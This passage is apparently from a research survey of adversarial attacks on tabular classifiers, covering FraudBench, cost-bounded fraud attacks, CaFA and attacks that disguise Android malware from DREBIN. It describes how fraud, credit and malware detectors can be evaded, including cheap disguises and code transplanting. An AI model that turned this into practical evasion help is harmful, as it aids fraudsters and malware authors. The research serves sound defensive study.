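*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) includes such trees and examines how much the handling of constraints affects the measured result. It uses Lending Club loans and three collections of card payments: IEEE-CIS (online purchases), Sparkov (simulated payments) and CCFD (real payments with anonymised features). In the main experiment, the CAPGD attack runs for ten steps against a small neural network. It can change each feature by at most 0.1 after preprocessing, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for a numeric feature.

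They repeat the attack under four protocols:

- **No constraints.** CAPGD runs without any of the rules it was designed to respect.
- **Filtering afterwards.** The same altered records go through a validity check, and only the valid ones count.
- **Repair at each step.** After every step, the program recomputes the instalment (for loans) or restores proper one-hot categories (for payments).
- **Repair plus a mask.** The program also sets the change to zero for every immutable feature, such as bureau data or the payment company's internal scores.

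The table shows how many altered records were valid and changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs. The first column applies to both of the first two protocols because filtering creates no new successes.

| Data | Unconstrained attack, valid successes only | Repair at each step | Repair plus mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
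| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A tester who filtered the Lending Club results would find about four dangerous records among some 26,800 and might conclude that the model was safe. The same attack with the instalment formula built in finds more than 2,000. If the attack changes the loan amount and the instalment separately, the two will almost never agree, even though the attacker could easily have made them agree. Filtering therefore mostly measures how badly the attack suits the data. The 2021 experiment with the solver and the repaired image attack in the FENCE study of malicious domains also suggest this.

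The counts are a less reliable measure of danger to the lender. FraudBench counts any changed prediction, so its totals can include good loans that the model now classifies as defaults, which no applicant wants. TabularBench avoids this by attacking only the loans that did default.

**Why the mask helps on loans and hurts on card payments.** On loans, the mask raised the number of valid records that fooled the model from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, even though it left the attacker fewer features to change. With repair alone, 73.2% of the successful records were valid, so the attack must have fooled the model about 2,829 times in all. With the mask, it fooled the model 2,832.3 times, and every one of those records was valid. Freezing the lender's and the bureau's features thus barely changed how often the attack fooled the model, because the remaining features were enough. It also stopped the attack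 from breaking rules that the repair did not cover, probably including the one about open and total accounts.

On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 successes with repair alone, valid or not, and only 4.3 with the mask, because the mask froze the features the attack needed. Zeng and colleagues conclude that validity and attacker capability are separate matters, and that the danger depends on how much the features an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on. The result therefore also depends heavily on who writes the mask. Many of the 392 original features in IEEE-CIS are opaque, and the researchers call their mask conservative. If fraudsters can influence a few more of those features than the mask allows, the estimate of 4.3 successes is too low.

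FraudBench's main measure of model quality is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the model ranks frauds above legitimate records. Precision is the share of flagged records that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. For Lending Club, PR-AUC falls from 0.308 without an attack to its floor of 0.105 under the unconstrained attack, and it stays there under both repair protocols.

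About a fifth of the loans defaulted, so a random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.2. Ranking every default below every repaid loan would give about 0.11. The unconstrained attack had therefore already made the ranking about as bad as possible, so PR-AUC could not distinguish the protocols. The count of valid successes could, which supports the researchers' advice to report both.

### Categories that the attack could not change

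The one-hot repair can prevent an attack with a small budget from ever changing a category, a limitation the FraudBench paper does not discuss. After each step, the program applies argmax, setting the largest value in a group of one-hot columns to 1 and the others to 0. As in the earlier example of TCP and UDP, a budget of 0.1 can move a category only from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), and the repair restores (1, 0). The next step starts from (1, 0) again, with the budget still measured from the original record, so small changes cannot add up over several steps.

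The category changes only if the second value overtakes the first, which requires a budget above 0.5. Zeng and colleagues describe standardising the numeric features and one-hot encoding the categorical ones. If the one-hot columns keep the values 0 and 1, as that description suggests, the repair effectively freezes every categorical feature at a budget of 0.1.

The Sparkov results fit this explanation. The unconstrained attack cut PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005, while the attack with repair cut it only to 0.440. Most of the damage apparently came from impossible category values, such as a customer who lives partly in Ohio and partly in Texas. Once the repair undid those changes, the attack could work only through the numeric features.

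FraudBench therefore does not test what happens when a fraudster uses a different card, buys a different type of product or gives a different purpose for a loan. These may be some of the easiest changes to make. In the example record, switching from 36 to 60 months at the same rate would lower the instalment from $332.14 to $222.44, far more than a small cut in the loan amount would. The counts of 93.7 and 17.0 for the card payments are best read as results for changes to numerical features alone.

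The standard test in TabularBench may have the same gap. It limits attacks to an L2 distance of 0.5, but switching between one-hot categories requires a distance of about 1.41 if the columns keep the values 0 and 1. A better test would run the numeric attack once for each permitted category, with that category fixed, and would separately limit how many categories the attacker may change.

The numeric repair has a smaller side effect. FraudBench recomputes the instalment after checking the budget, so the final instalment can lie slightly outside the budget. This seems harmless, since the applicant doesn't choose the instalment. Zeng and colleagues regard the budget as a stress test and suggest replacing it with one based on money and profit.

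### Model rankings and defences

CAPGD needs gradients, which decision trees don't provide, so Zeng and colleagues compared kinds of model using Square Attack, a black-box method from image research that makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack. They tested the neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a logistic regression. The table gives PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack, then under the filtered one.

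| Data | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109, then 0.432 | 0.037, then 0.548 | 0.063, then 0.516 |
| Lending Club | 0.121, then 0.305 | 0.179, then 0.360 | 0.139, then 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003, then 0.625 | 0.109, then 0.678 | 0.074, then 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, filtering completely reverses the models' ranking, with the neural network falling from first to last and XGBoost rising from last to first. On Lending Club, filtering moves the ensemble narrowly ahead of XGBoost. A bank that used these scores to choose a model could therefore choose differently depending on whether filtering is applied.

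The filtered ranking is not necessarily the right one. The neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores without any attack (0.433, 0.308 and 0.626). In the CAPGD experiment, filtering left no altered IEEE-CIS records, yet the reported PR-AUC was 0.433, exactly the score without an attack. The program therefore seems to have replaced invalid altered records with the originals. If so, the filtered ranking mostly compares how well the models perform without an attack. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with in-attack repair, so the most important ranking, against an attacker who follows the rules, is still missing.

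They also compared defences for the neural network under the strictest protocol, repair plus mask.

| Data | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, input validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Adversarial training did best on all three. On Lending Club, the defended model scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended model did without an attack. That score is surprisingly high, perhaps because the training improved the model in general, or because CAPGD missed changes that a search would have found, as it did on the botnet traffic. FraudBench leaves tests with MOEVA and CAA to future work.

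Input validation here means clipping any number more than three standard deviations from the average. An attack that moves each number by a tenth of a standard deviation will rarely push a value past that limit, so the defence catches almost none of these changes. Clipping does alter genuine extreme values, such as unusually large payments, which a fraud detector may need. This would explain why the defence worsened the scores on both sets of card payments.

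The ensemble scored only 0.030 on IEEE-CIS and 0.093 on Sparkov in the same comparison. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper lists the masked protocol only for CAPGD, which cannot compute gradients through the ensemble's trees. The CCFD results are also of little use, because one run's test set contains only about ten frauds and the scores vary widely from run to run.

### Attackers who see only the decision

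A rejected applicant usually learns only the decision, not the score behind it. An attack that needs only decisions is called a label-only attack. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes one for tables with mixed feature types. The attack ranks the features by their influence on the prediction, then makes larger and larger changes until the label flips. For a categorical feature, it substitutes another valid category. It then searches between the last record that kept the old label and the first that flipped it to find where the decision changes. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values as long as the new label holds.

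On credit-card applications, the attack succeeded in 95.7% to 100% of cases against eight models, from logistic regression to large pretrained networks. It took no more than ten iterations on average against any model. But one iteration can involve several queries, and the ranking relies on SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. An attacker normally has to query the model many times or build a substitute to compute these values, and the paper does not count those queries. A lender might well notice hundreds of nearly identical applications from one person.

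Some of the reported successes may not be model errors. Kazoom and colleagues report 100% success on a dataset of weights on a balance, where the model predicts which way the scale tips. If the attack moves a weight, the scale may really tip the other way, making the new prediction correct. They also report 100% on finished games of noughts and crosses, where changing one square can change the winner. Credit has no such exact rule, but an applicant with a much higher income may deserve approval. The results table doesn't list the sizes of the changes, so it's difficult to judge how many of the successes were errors.

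In a second test of their intrusion detector, Silva and colleagues used two label-only attacks from image research to try to make 737 records look benign. Both attacks succeeded on every record when they could write any value into any column. Repairing the categories and whole numbers afterwards cut the success rate to 48.3% for HopSkipJump and 12.2% for Boundary Attack. They suggest enforcing validity at every step of the attack in future, and FraudBench's results indicate that this could raise the rates considerably.

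FraudBench includes a few unconstrained HopSkipJump runs against XGBoost. On CCFD, where no rules apply, PR-AUC fell to 0.002, compared with 0.774 under Square Attack. Part of this gap may arise because HopSkipJump normally searches for the smallest change that flips the label rather than keeping to a fixed budget. Even so, the Square Attack result alone would be weak grounds for calling the model robust.

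### Models that learn from the records they are given

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are pretrained on huge numbers of synthetic tables. To classify a loan, the user gives the model the new application and a few thousand past loans with their outcomes, which are called the context. The model predicts the new loan's outcome without further training.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) used CAA to attack two tabular foundation models without changing the context. The table shows the share of defaulting Lending Club loans that each model detected.

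| Model | Kind | No attack | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | Neural network | 66.0% | 52.6% |
| Random forest | Decision trees | 64.6% | 27.5% |
| XGBoost | Decision trees | 67.9% | 10.3% |
| TabICL | Foundation model | 59.6% | 10.2% |
| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 59.7% | 9.0% |
| VIME | Neural network | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| RLN | Neural network | 68.1% | 0.0% |

On these loans, the foundation models are about as easy to fool as XGBoost, and an attacker doesn't need access to them. Adversarial examples made for VIME reduced TabPFNv2 to 9.9% and TabICL to 8.8%, about as low as the direct attack did. Examples made for TabPFNv2 also cut XGBoost from 67.9% to 32.7%. A foundation model needs no training, so it is a convenient substitute model for an attacker with only a few thousand records.

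Changing the context is also a new way to defend the model. Djilani and colleagues replaced records in it with adversarial versions that kept their correct labels, and left the model unchanged. On Lending Club, this raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. The best adversarially trained networks in TabularBench do much better, but they have to be trained for the task.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight kinds of distortion, including misleading training rows and rescaled values. TabPFN had higher average accuracy under all eight, though one difference was within the margin of error. This suggests that foundation models cope with damaged data about as well as conventional models do, but the eight tests don't cover an attacker who tailors changes to a single record.

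*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on network records with random noise of the same maximum size, a control that most such experiments lack. The models tested were TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost. Every feature was mutable and no rules linked them, so the altered records may not match any real traffic. Against TabPFN-2.5, the attack beat noise by up to 38 percentage points on one dataset and 54 on the other. Against TabICL on the first dataset, it led by 35 points at a budget of 0.05 standard deviations but by less than one point at 0.5. Almost any change worked at the larger budget, so the high success rate there is little evidence of the attacker's skill. Running the same control on the Lending Club records would show how many of FraudBench's 2,832.3 successes required an attack rather than random noise.

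## What each change costs the attacker: fraud, bots and loans

FraudBench's mask divides features into those a fraudster can change and those they can't, but it doesn't account for what each change costs. Faking the type of device behind a payment takes a bit of software, while paying with a different type of card may mean buying a stolen one for about $20. Kireev and colleagues therefore limit how much money the attacker can spend instead of how far the features can move. They also train models against attackers who compare the cost of the changes with what the fraud will bring in.

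### Why imperceptibility doesn't carry over to tables

Image researchers usually require an attack to be invisible. It's unclear what that would mean for data in a table. Kireev and colleagues ask whether changing $200 to $201, or an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. They add that the answer may not matter, because a fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past the detector has succeeded, however visible the change.

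Djilani and colleagues describe LowProFool, an attack by Ballet and others that mostly changes features experts consider unimportant. This makes sense if a person will look at the record. Kireev and colleagues reply that the attacker can treat the risk of discovery as one more cost. If a reviewer would stop a $2,000 fraud 5% of the time, the attacker can subtract $100 from the fraud's expected value.

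They also drop the usual requirement that the altered record keep its true class. This seems harmless for card payments, since a fraudulent payment is still fraudulent when sent from an iPhone. Dropping it is more doubtful for loans, where a real rise in income may justify approval.

### A spending limit or a profit target

Kireev and colleagues define two attackers. The cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget ε and accepts any disguise that fools the model and satisfies

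c(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here c is the total cost of the individual changes that turn the original record x into x′. Some earlier work on decision trees limited each feature separately, but an attacker who can afford any one change may not be able to afford all of them.

The utility-bounded attacker considers profit. The gain g is what a successful attack brings in, and the utility is the gain minus the cost. This attacker goes ahead only if

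g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

where τ is the smallest profit they will accept. Suppose two fraudsters need the same disguise, a new card type, email domain and device type, for $20.30 in total.

| | Payment of $25 | Payment of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the disguise | $20.30 | $20.30 |
| Utility | $4.70 | $1,979.70 |
| Cost-bounded attacker with $10 | Gives up | Gives up |
| Cost-bounded attacker with $30 | Attacks | Attacks |
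| Utility-bounded attacker who wants $10 | Gives up | Attacks |

The cost-bounded attacker has the same budget for both payments, which is unrealistic for someone motivated by profit. If the attacker can't change the gain g, a profit target τ amounts to a separate budget of g − τ for each record. Here the budgets would be $15 for the small payment and $1,990 for the large one.

Kireev and colleagues trace the idea of attacker cost to 2005 work by Lowd and Meek. They say researchers largely replaced it with mathematical distances after the discovery of adversarial images.

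### Universal Greedy: confidence per dollar

To find affordable disguises, Kireev and colleagues treat every feasible record as a point in a network. A link joins two records that differ in one feature, and the price of that change is the length of the link. For continuous features, the search considers only a grid of values. Their algorithm, Universal Greedy, starts at the original record and repeatedly follows the link with the highest value of

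(rise in the model's confidence in the class the attacker wants) / (cost of the change)

Suppose a detector gives a payment a "legitimate" score of 0.30 and only lets through payments that score above 0.50. The scores are invented, but the prices below come from the study.

| Change | Price | Rise in score | Rise per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email domain | $0.20 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Device type | $0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
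| Card type | $20.00 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |

The greedy search changes the email domain first, which raises the score to 0.42. It then rescores the remaining changes, picks the device, and finally has to buy the card, for a total of $20.30. The card alone would have raised the score to 0.55 for $20, so the search spent 30 cents more than necessary.

The waste was usually small in the experiments too. Kireev and colleagues compared Universal Greedy's results on IEEE-CIS with those of an exhaustive search for the cheapest disguise. Against TabNet, Universal Greedy spent 3% more than the minimum on average. Across all the models, it spent 1.8 times the minimum on average, though the median disguise cost only the minimum and a few cost over 100 times that.

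Like MOEVA, Universal Greedy needs only the model's scores and works on decision trees. But it can take thousands of queries, so a fraudster would do better to practise on a substitute model than to send that many test payments.

### What the attacks cost and earned

Kireev and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets. They took some prices from darknet markets and made up others for illustration.

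| Data | What the attacker can change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot: 3,400 accounts, some run by bots | Likes and retweets per tweet ($0.025 each), tweets and replies ($2 each) | Number of followers |
| IEEE-CIS: about 600,000 card payments | Device type ($0.10), email domain ($0.20), card type ($20) | Payment amount |
| HomeCredit: 300,000 loan applicants | 28 of 33 features, from the hour of the application ($0.10) to education ($1,000) | Loan amount |

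The next table gives success rates averaged over logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet. In the last column, the attacker may spend up to the amount gained.

| Data | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Up to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 45.3% ($10) | 56.6% ($30) | 56.2% |
| TwitterBot | 80.2% ($1,000) | 85.4% ($10,000) | 21.6% |

On IEEE-CIS, a card costs more than $10, so attackers with a $10 budget spent at most 30 cents. The model still failed 45.3% of the time against them, which is a serious weakness. The paper also reports a rate of 68.2% for an unlimited budget, which is hard to explain. All three changes together cost $20.30, so a $30 budget should already cover them, and wider searches with no spending limit reached only about 56%.

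The TwitterBot results show more clearly why profit should be counted. With $1,000 to spend, attackers could disguise most of the accounts, but only about a fifth of the attacks recovered their cost. That share depends on the value of a follower, which the study in effect sets at one dollar.

The average successful attack on IEEE-CIS earned between about $10 and $125, depending on the model. TabNet was the most vulnerable, with almost every attack succeeding. On HomeCredit the average profit was $400,000 to $600,000. This counts the whole loan as profit, as if no one repaid anything, so it overstates what an ordinary borrower would gain by lying.

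### Deleting every feature the attacker can change

Before testing a defence, Kireev and colleagues built a simple baseline classifier by replacing every changeable feature with zero, both in training and in use. No attack in their threat model can affect this classifier, so a more complicated defence is worth having only if it is more accurate.

| Data | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with changeable features deleted | Accuracy of random guessing |
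|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.566 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.755 | 0.685 | 0.500 |
| HomeCredit | 0.680 | 0.556 | 0.501 |

On TwitterBot, deleting the features attackers can change lowers performance by 0.2 percentage points and solves the problem, so the researchers trained no other defence there. On HomeCredit, deletion leaves five features and a model not much better than guessing. Like every other defence in the study, deletion relies on a complete list of what attackers can change.

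### Training against affordable changes

Universal Greedy is too slow for adversarial training. PGD is faster, but it needs a continuous region in which to move and a quick way to project back into it. Kireev and colleagues therefore replace the true costs with an approximation that never exceeds them:

cost = Σ mᵢ · ½‖Δᵢ‖₁ + Σ (uⱼ · riseⱼ + dⱼ · fallⱼ)

The first sum covers the categorical features. Δᵢ is the change in a feature's one-hot columns, and mᵢ is the price of the cheapest switch to another category. Changing an email domain from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) gives an L1 distance of 2. Half of that is 1, so the change costs the full $0.20. The second sum covers the numeric features, with separate prices uⱼ and dⱼ for each unit of increase or decrease.

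The records an attacker can reach within the budget form a weighted L1 ball, which extends further along features that are cheap to change than along expensive ones. If a PGD step exceeds the budget, projection shrinks the changes until their total cost is back within it, shrinking the expensive changes most.

Some costs, such as that of raising a credit score, are not proportional to the change. In "piggybacking", someone with good credit shares an account with the applicant for a fee. The study assumes that each deal costs $10,000 and closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. If the program uses log₂(1 − score) instead of the score, each deal becomes a step of the same length, and the formula above applies.

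The approximation includes every change the attacker can afford, but also many that are impossible. With $10 to spend at $0.20 per switch, PGD could change the email columns to the impossible values (1, 100, 0). A model that has to resist such records may lose accuracy without any benefit.

For profit-seeking attackers, the only difference is that each record has its own budget, which is the gain g minus τ, or zero if g is below τ.

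### Training for the wrong attacker

Training against the right kind of attacker mostly worked. Cost-bounded attackers made money only if they spent more than the defender had assumed. On IEEE-CIS, though, training for a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that deletion was the better choice. This is expected, because $30 buys all three changes, and a model can't learn much from features that every fraudster can set at will.

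A defender may not know which attacker to expect. Cost-based training helped against profit-seeking attackers on IEEE-CIS but did little on HomeCredit. A model trained for a $4,000 budget let attackers earn more per successful attack than an undefended model did.

The price list may explain this. Changing every listed HomeCredit feature except income would cost about $4,340, while one credit-score deal costs $10,000. A model trained against a $4,000 attack budget should therefore rely less on most of the features that are cheap to change and more on credit scores. But an attacker seeking a $600,000 loan can easily pay for several deals. Cost-based training also protects the largest loan no more than the smallest.

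The measure of profit may also explain part of the result, because it averages over successful attacks only. If a defence stops small frauds but misses large ones, the average rises even though the attackers' total income falls. Total income would have been a better measure of harm to the lender.

Utility-based training improved robustness against both types of attacker. With τ at $500,000, a $600,000 loan gets a training budget of $100,000, ten times the largest budget of any cost-bounded attacker in the tests. Loans below $500,000 get no budget, though they may benefit from the model's training on larger ones. Even with τ at $1 million, attackers' success fell by 40% with no loss of accuracy. Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-based training when the attacker's aim is unknown. Its advantage is less clear against cost-bounded attackers, since cost-based training did better for small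 budgets and utility-based training did better for the largest.

### How far to trust the prices

A bank doesn't know what its attackers pay to change each feature. Kireev and colleagues argue that it needs only a lower bound on these costs, because a model that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs. This is correct, but the lower the assumed costs, the more features the model must avoid relying on, until the defence is no better than deleting those features.

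A safe lower bound on the attacker's cost may also be lower than it looks. For example, a gang that already has many stolen cards pays almost nothing extra to use a different one. Adding up the cost of changing each feature can also overstate the total, since moving house once may change several address features. A defender who trains against profit-seeking attackers also needs an upper bound on their gain, because underestimating it leaves too little protection against the most valuable frauds.

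The study treats the changeable features as independent and says it avoids dependent ones, but three of HomeCredit's address features depend on each other. They record whether an applicant's registered region differs from where they live, whether it differs from where they work, and whether the regions where they live and work differ. If two of these pairs match, the third must too, so a record can't have exactly one "yes". The attack can change each answer separately for $100, so some of its successes may be impossible records that a lender's software could reject.

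**Fixed gain.** The main experiments also assume that the attacker can't change the gain. In an extra test on IEEE-CIS, fraudsters could raise the payment amount at a cost of $1 for each dollar added. Undefended and cost-trained models gave much the same results as before. Utility-trained models still did better than undefended ones, but training for a stricter profit target no longer reliably made them more robust. The paper's summary, that dropping the assumption makes no significant difference, therefore overstates how well its defence holds up. The test is also mild, because a larger payment brings no extra profit when each added dollar costs $1. Someone spending a stranger's money can raise a payment from $200 to $2,000 at no cost.

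### Robust embeddings for categories

Some email domains cost an attacker much more than others, so a single price for changing the domain is too crude. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a table of prices for every switch from one category to another. A Yahoo address costs $0.12 from an online shop. An EarthLink address costs about $50 because it requires a subscription to the internet provider. New users can't get an rr.com address, so a detector can keep treating one as a sign that a user is legitimate.

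Their version of PGD also rules out the impossible encoding (1, 100, 0). After each step, it projects the record in turn onto the set of changes within the attacker's budget and the set of records whose one-hot groups have non-negative entries that add up to 1. Fractions such as (0.8, 0.2, 0) remain possible. In every setting tested, TabNet models trained this way were more accurate than those trained with the earlier method, both with and without an attack.

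The same study extends the defence to decision trees, which PGD can't train. It uses embeddings, the short lists of numbers by which a neural network represents each category, and works in three steps:

1. Train a neural network, alternating between ordinary training for most of it and adversarial training for the embeddings alone. Categories that an attacker can cheaply swap should end up with similar embeddings.
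2. Merge embeddings that lie very close together into their average.
3. Train ordinary trees on the merged embeddings.

Trees need the second step, merging, because they can separate any two values, however close. On a set of bank account applications (BAF), one tree-based model scored 48.3% under attack without merging and 70.9% with it. Merging didn't help when the embeddings were random.

The table gives the accuracy of LightGBM, a widely used tree model. "Credit" is a set of simulated card purchases.

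| Data and attacker's budget | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Robust embeddings, no attack | Robust embeddings, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | 81.2% | 53.9% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| BAF, $1 | 74.1% | 49.2% | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| Credit, $100 | 83.1% | 69.9% | 79.6% | 72.5% |

On these figures, the defence raises overall accuracy if more than about 7% of fraudsters disguise themselves on IEEE-CIS, 25% on BAF and 57% on Credit. The test data contain equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate cases, so the thresholds would differ at a real bank, where false alarms on legitimate payments matter much more. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that in some applications a small loss of accuracy could cost more than the attacks.

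The embeddings study leaves out the deletion baseline, so we can't tell how much the embeddings add. A random forest with robust embeddings scored 81.0% on IEEE-CIS both with and without an attack, so the attacker's changes apparently had no effect on it. Deleting the device type and the email domain would also prevent a $10 attacker from affecting the model, which could still use the card type.

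### CaFA: cost without a price list

Someone has to collect prices again for every new kind of data. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, instead use two quantities that a program can compute for any table. The first is the largest change to any numeric feature, as a share of that feature's range. They cap this share at one thirtieth. The second is the number of changed features. After each successful attack, the program freezes the feature that contributed least and tries again with the rest.

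CaFA also learns which values can occur together. It uses denial constraints, which are database rules that forbid certain combinations of values across two records. For example, two customers can't share a postcode but live in different states. A program extracts the rules from the training data and tolerates a few exceptions, so one faulty record doesn't make it discard a true rule. A solver then repairs each adversarial example to satisfy the rules, changing as few features as it can.

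To test the rules, Ben-Tov and colleagues corrupted genuine bank marketing records in ways that break known facts about the data. A set of 5,000 denial constraints rejected 75.1% of the corrupted records and accepted 88.3% of the genuine ones. The learning method from Sheatsley and colleagues' 2021 study produced 51,000 rules, which accepted 99.1% of the genuine records but rejected only 7.9% of the corrupted ones.

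CaFA's results are also relevant to that study's claim that constraints make models more robust. On the same phishing data, with rules learned by the 2021 method, 87.6% of CaFA's examples both obeyed the rules and fooled the model, compared with at most 60% for the 2021 attacks. This is further evidence that the earlier result depended heavily on the choice of attack.

The researchers then tried the attacks on 11 real phishing pages by editing their code and addresses by hand. They succeeded with up to about 55% of the pages without changing how they looked. Keeping the changes few and small helped. For example, a very different web address might have required buying a new domain. The learned rules did not help because they did not capture subtle relationships between features, such as the shares of different kinds of hyperlink.

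CaFA's cost measure is a rough substitute for money. It counts a new device type and a new card type as one changed feature each, although one costs 200 times as much as the other. The measure suits a developer who wants a quick test on unfamiliar data, but it can't show whether an attack would be profitable.

### How many attack papers count the cost

Few researchers have followed Kireev and colleagues in measuring attacks in money. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 34 of 53 studies built a mathematical norm into the attack's objective. The reviewers assessed each study on eight practical points, including speed and feasibility, but not on the attacker's expenses. They single out one study, a 2020 attack on credit scoring, for measuring success by the money the bank lost. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared CaFA with nine earlier attacks and found that only one, Universal Greedy, used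 a monetary cost.

Convenience probably explains much of this. Djilani and colleagues knew of CaFA when they tested tabular foundation models, but chose CAPGD and CAA, partly because these came with ready-made datasets and constraints. Even FraudBench, which criticises existing tests for neglecting asymmetric attacker capability, limits its attacks in standard deviations rather than dollars.

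## Android apps: features that are present or absent

Many Android malware detectors use only binary features, which are 1 if an app contains a particular item, such as a permission or a web address, and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker can usually change a 0 to a 1 easily by adding the item to the app. To change a 1 to a 0, they have to remove or hide the item, which the malware may need in order to work.

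### The DREBIN features

An Android app comes as an APK file, a compressed archive that holds its code and a manifest. The manifest lists the app's parts and the permissions it requests. DREBIN, a detector from 2014, extracts features from both without running the app. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) lists eight groups of features.

| Source | What the features record |
|---|---|
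| Manifest | Hardware the app uses |
| Manifest | Permissions it requests |
| Manifest | Its components, such as screens and background services |
| Manifest | Intents, the system messages it responds to |
| Code | Calls to restricted system functions |
| Code | Permissions the code actually uses |
| Code | Calls to suspicious functions |
| Code | Network addresses |

Every distinct item in the training apps gets its own position in the vector. One position might stand for permission to send text messages and another for a single web address. The vectors that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used had 1,461,078 positions. Each app contains very few of these items. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, counted a median of 199 items per app in another collection. An app with 199 items would have zeros in more than 99.98% of 1,461,078 positions.

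DREBIN's classifier is linear. It adds up a weight for each item the app contains, plus a constant b:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

DREBIN classifies an app as malware if its score is above zero. Items typical of malware tend to have positive weights, and items typical of harmless apps tend to have negative ones. An attacker can leave the malicious code alone and add items with negative weights until the score drops below zero. Herzog and colleagues trace this method to 2005, when Lowd and Meek showed that spammers could get past filters by adding words common in legitimate email.

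Removing features is harder than adding them because the features that reveal malware are often the ones it needs to do harm. Malware that sends text messages to expensive numbers needs permission to send text messages. But adding 50 web addresses that the code never contacts doesn't stop the malware from working, and the phone's owner won't notice them. A limit on the number of changed features is therefore a poor description of what such an attacker can do.

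### Four conditions for an attack with real apps

Pierazzi and colleagues set out what an attack must achieve when the attacker has to produce a working object and not just a vector. The attacker applies a series of edits T to an app z and wants the detector to misclassify the result, T(z). Whoever designs the attack should state four things:

1. **Available transformations.** These are the edits that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing any.
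2. **Preserved semantics.** The altered app must still do what the original did. No program can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so the condition refers to a chosen set of tests that both versions must pass.
3. **Robustness to preprocessing.** The edits must survive any cleaning the defender does before the model sees the app, such as deleting unused code. If A is a cleaning step, then A(T(z)) must equal T(z).
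4. **Plausibility.** Someone who inspects the altered app should take it for a genuine one.

An earlier attack by Grosse and others shows why the third condition might matter. It added single lines to the manifest, which preserves the malware's behaviour, but Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could look for permissions the code never uses and delete them.

They also prove that if an altered app fools the model, its vector does too. A defender who can show that no permitted vector fools the model has therefore ruled out every real attack, as long as the permitted vectors include every vector that real edits can produce. The converse, that a successful vector guarantees a successful app, requires the stronger assumption that the attacker has an edit for every permitted change to the vector. This assumption holds for pixels, but edits to an app usually change more than the attacker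 intended.

### One feature that brings in three others

Pierazzi and colleagues write these unintended changes, the side-effect features, as η. If the attacker wants to change the vector x by δ, the altered app has the vector

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Suppose a malicious app has a score of +0.6. The attacker wants to add a weather screen from a harmless app, because that screen has a weight of −0.8. The screen's code refers to a function that finds the phone's location, which requires a permission, and to the address of a weather service. The weights below are invented.

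| Feature | Weight | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Original app | | +0.6 |
| Weather screen (intended) | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Location permission | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Call to the location function | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Address of the weather service | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The screen alone would have disguised the app, but with the screen's three side effects the app is still classified as malware. A second malicious app also scores +0.6 but already requests the location permission. That feature is already 1, so adding the permission again changes nothing, and the same code lowers this app's score to −0.1, which is enough to disguise it.

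### Transplanting code from harmless apps

To test their framework, Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies pieces of working code from harmless apps into malware. The copied code sits behind conditions that are always false, so it never runs, but this is hard to detect by analyzing the code without running it. The attacker knows everything about the detector. Each piece may add at most one permission, and it can't be one that Android lists as dangerous.

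The study used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious, with a random third set aside for testing. The attacks targeted the malware detector DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads weight more evenly across features so that an attacker has to change more of them. In one version of the attack, a malicious app only had to score low enough to be classified as harmless, while in the other it had to score about as low as a typical harmless app.

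| Detector | Target score | Apps altered without a software error | Evasion among those apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Just below the threshold | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | Like a typical harmless app | 85% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just below the threshold | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Like a typical harmless app | 73.3% | 100% |

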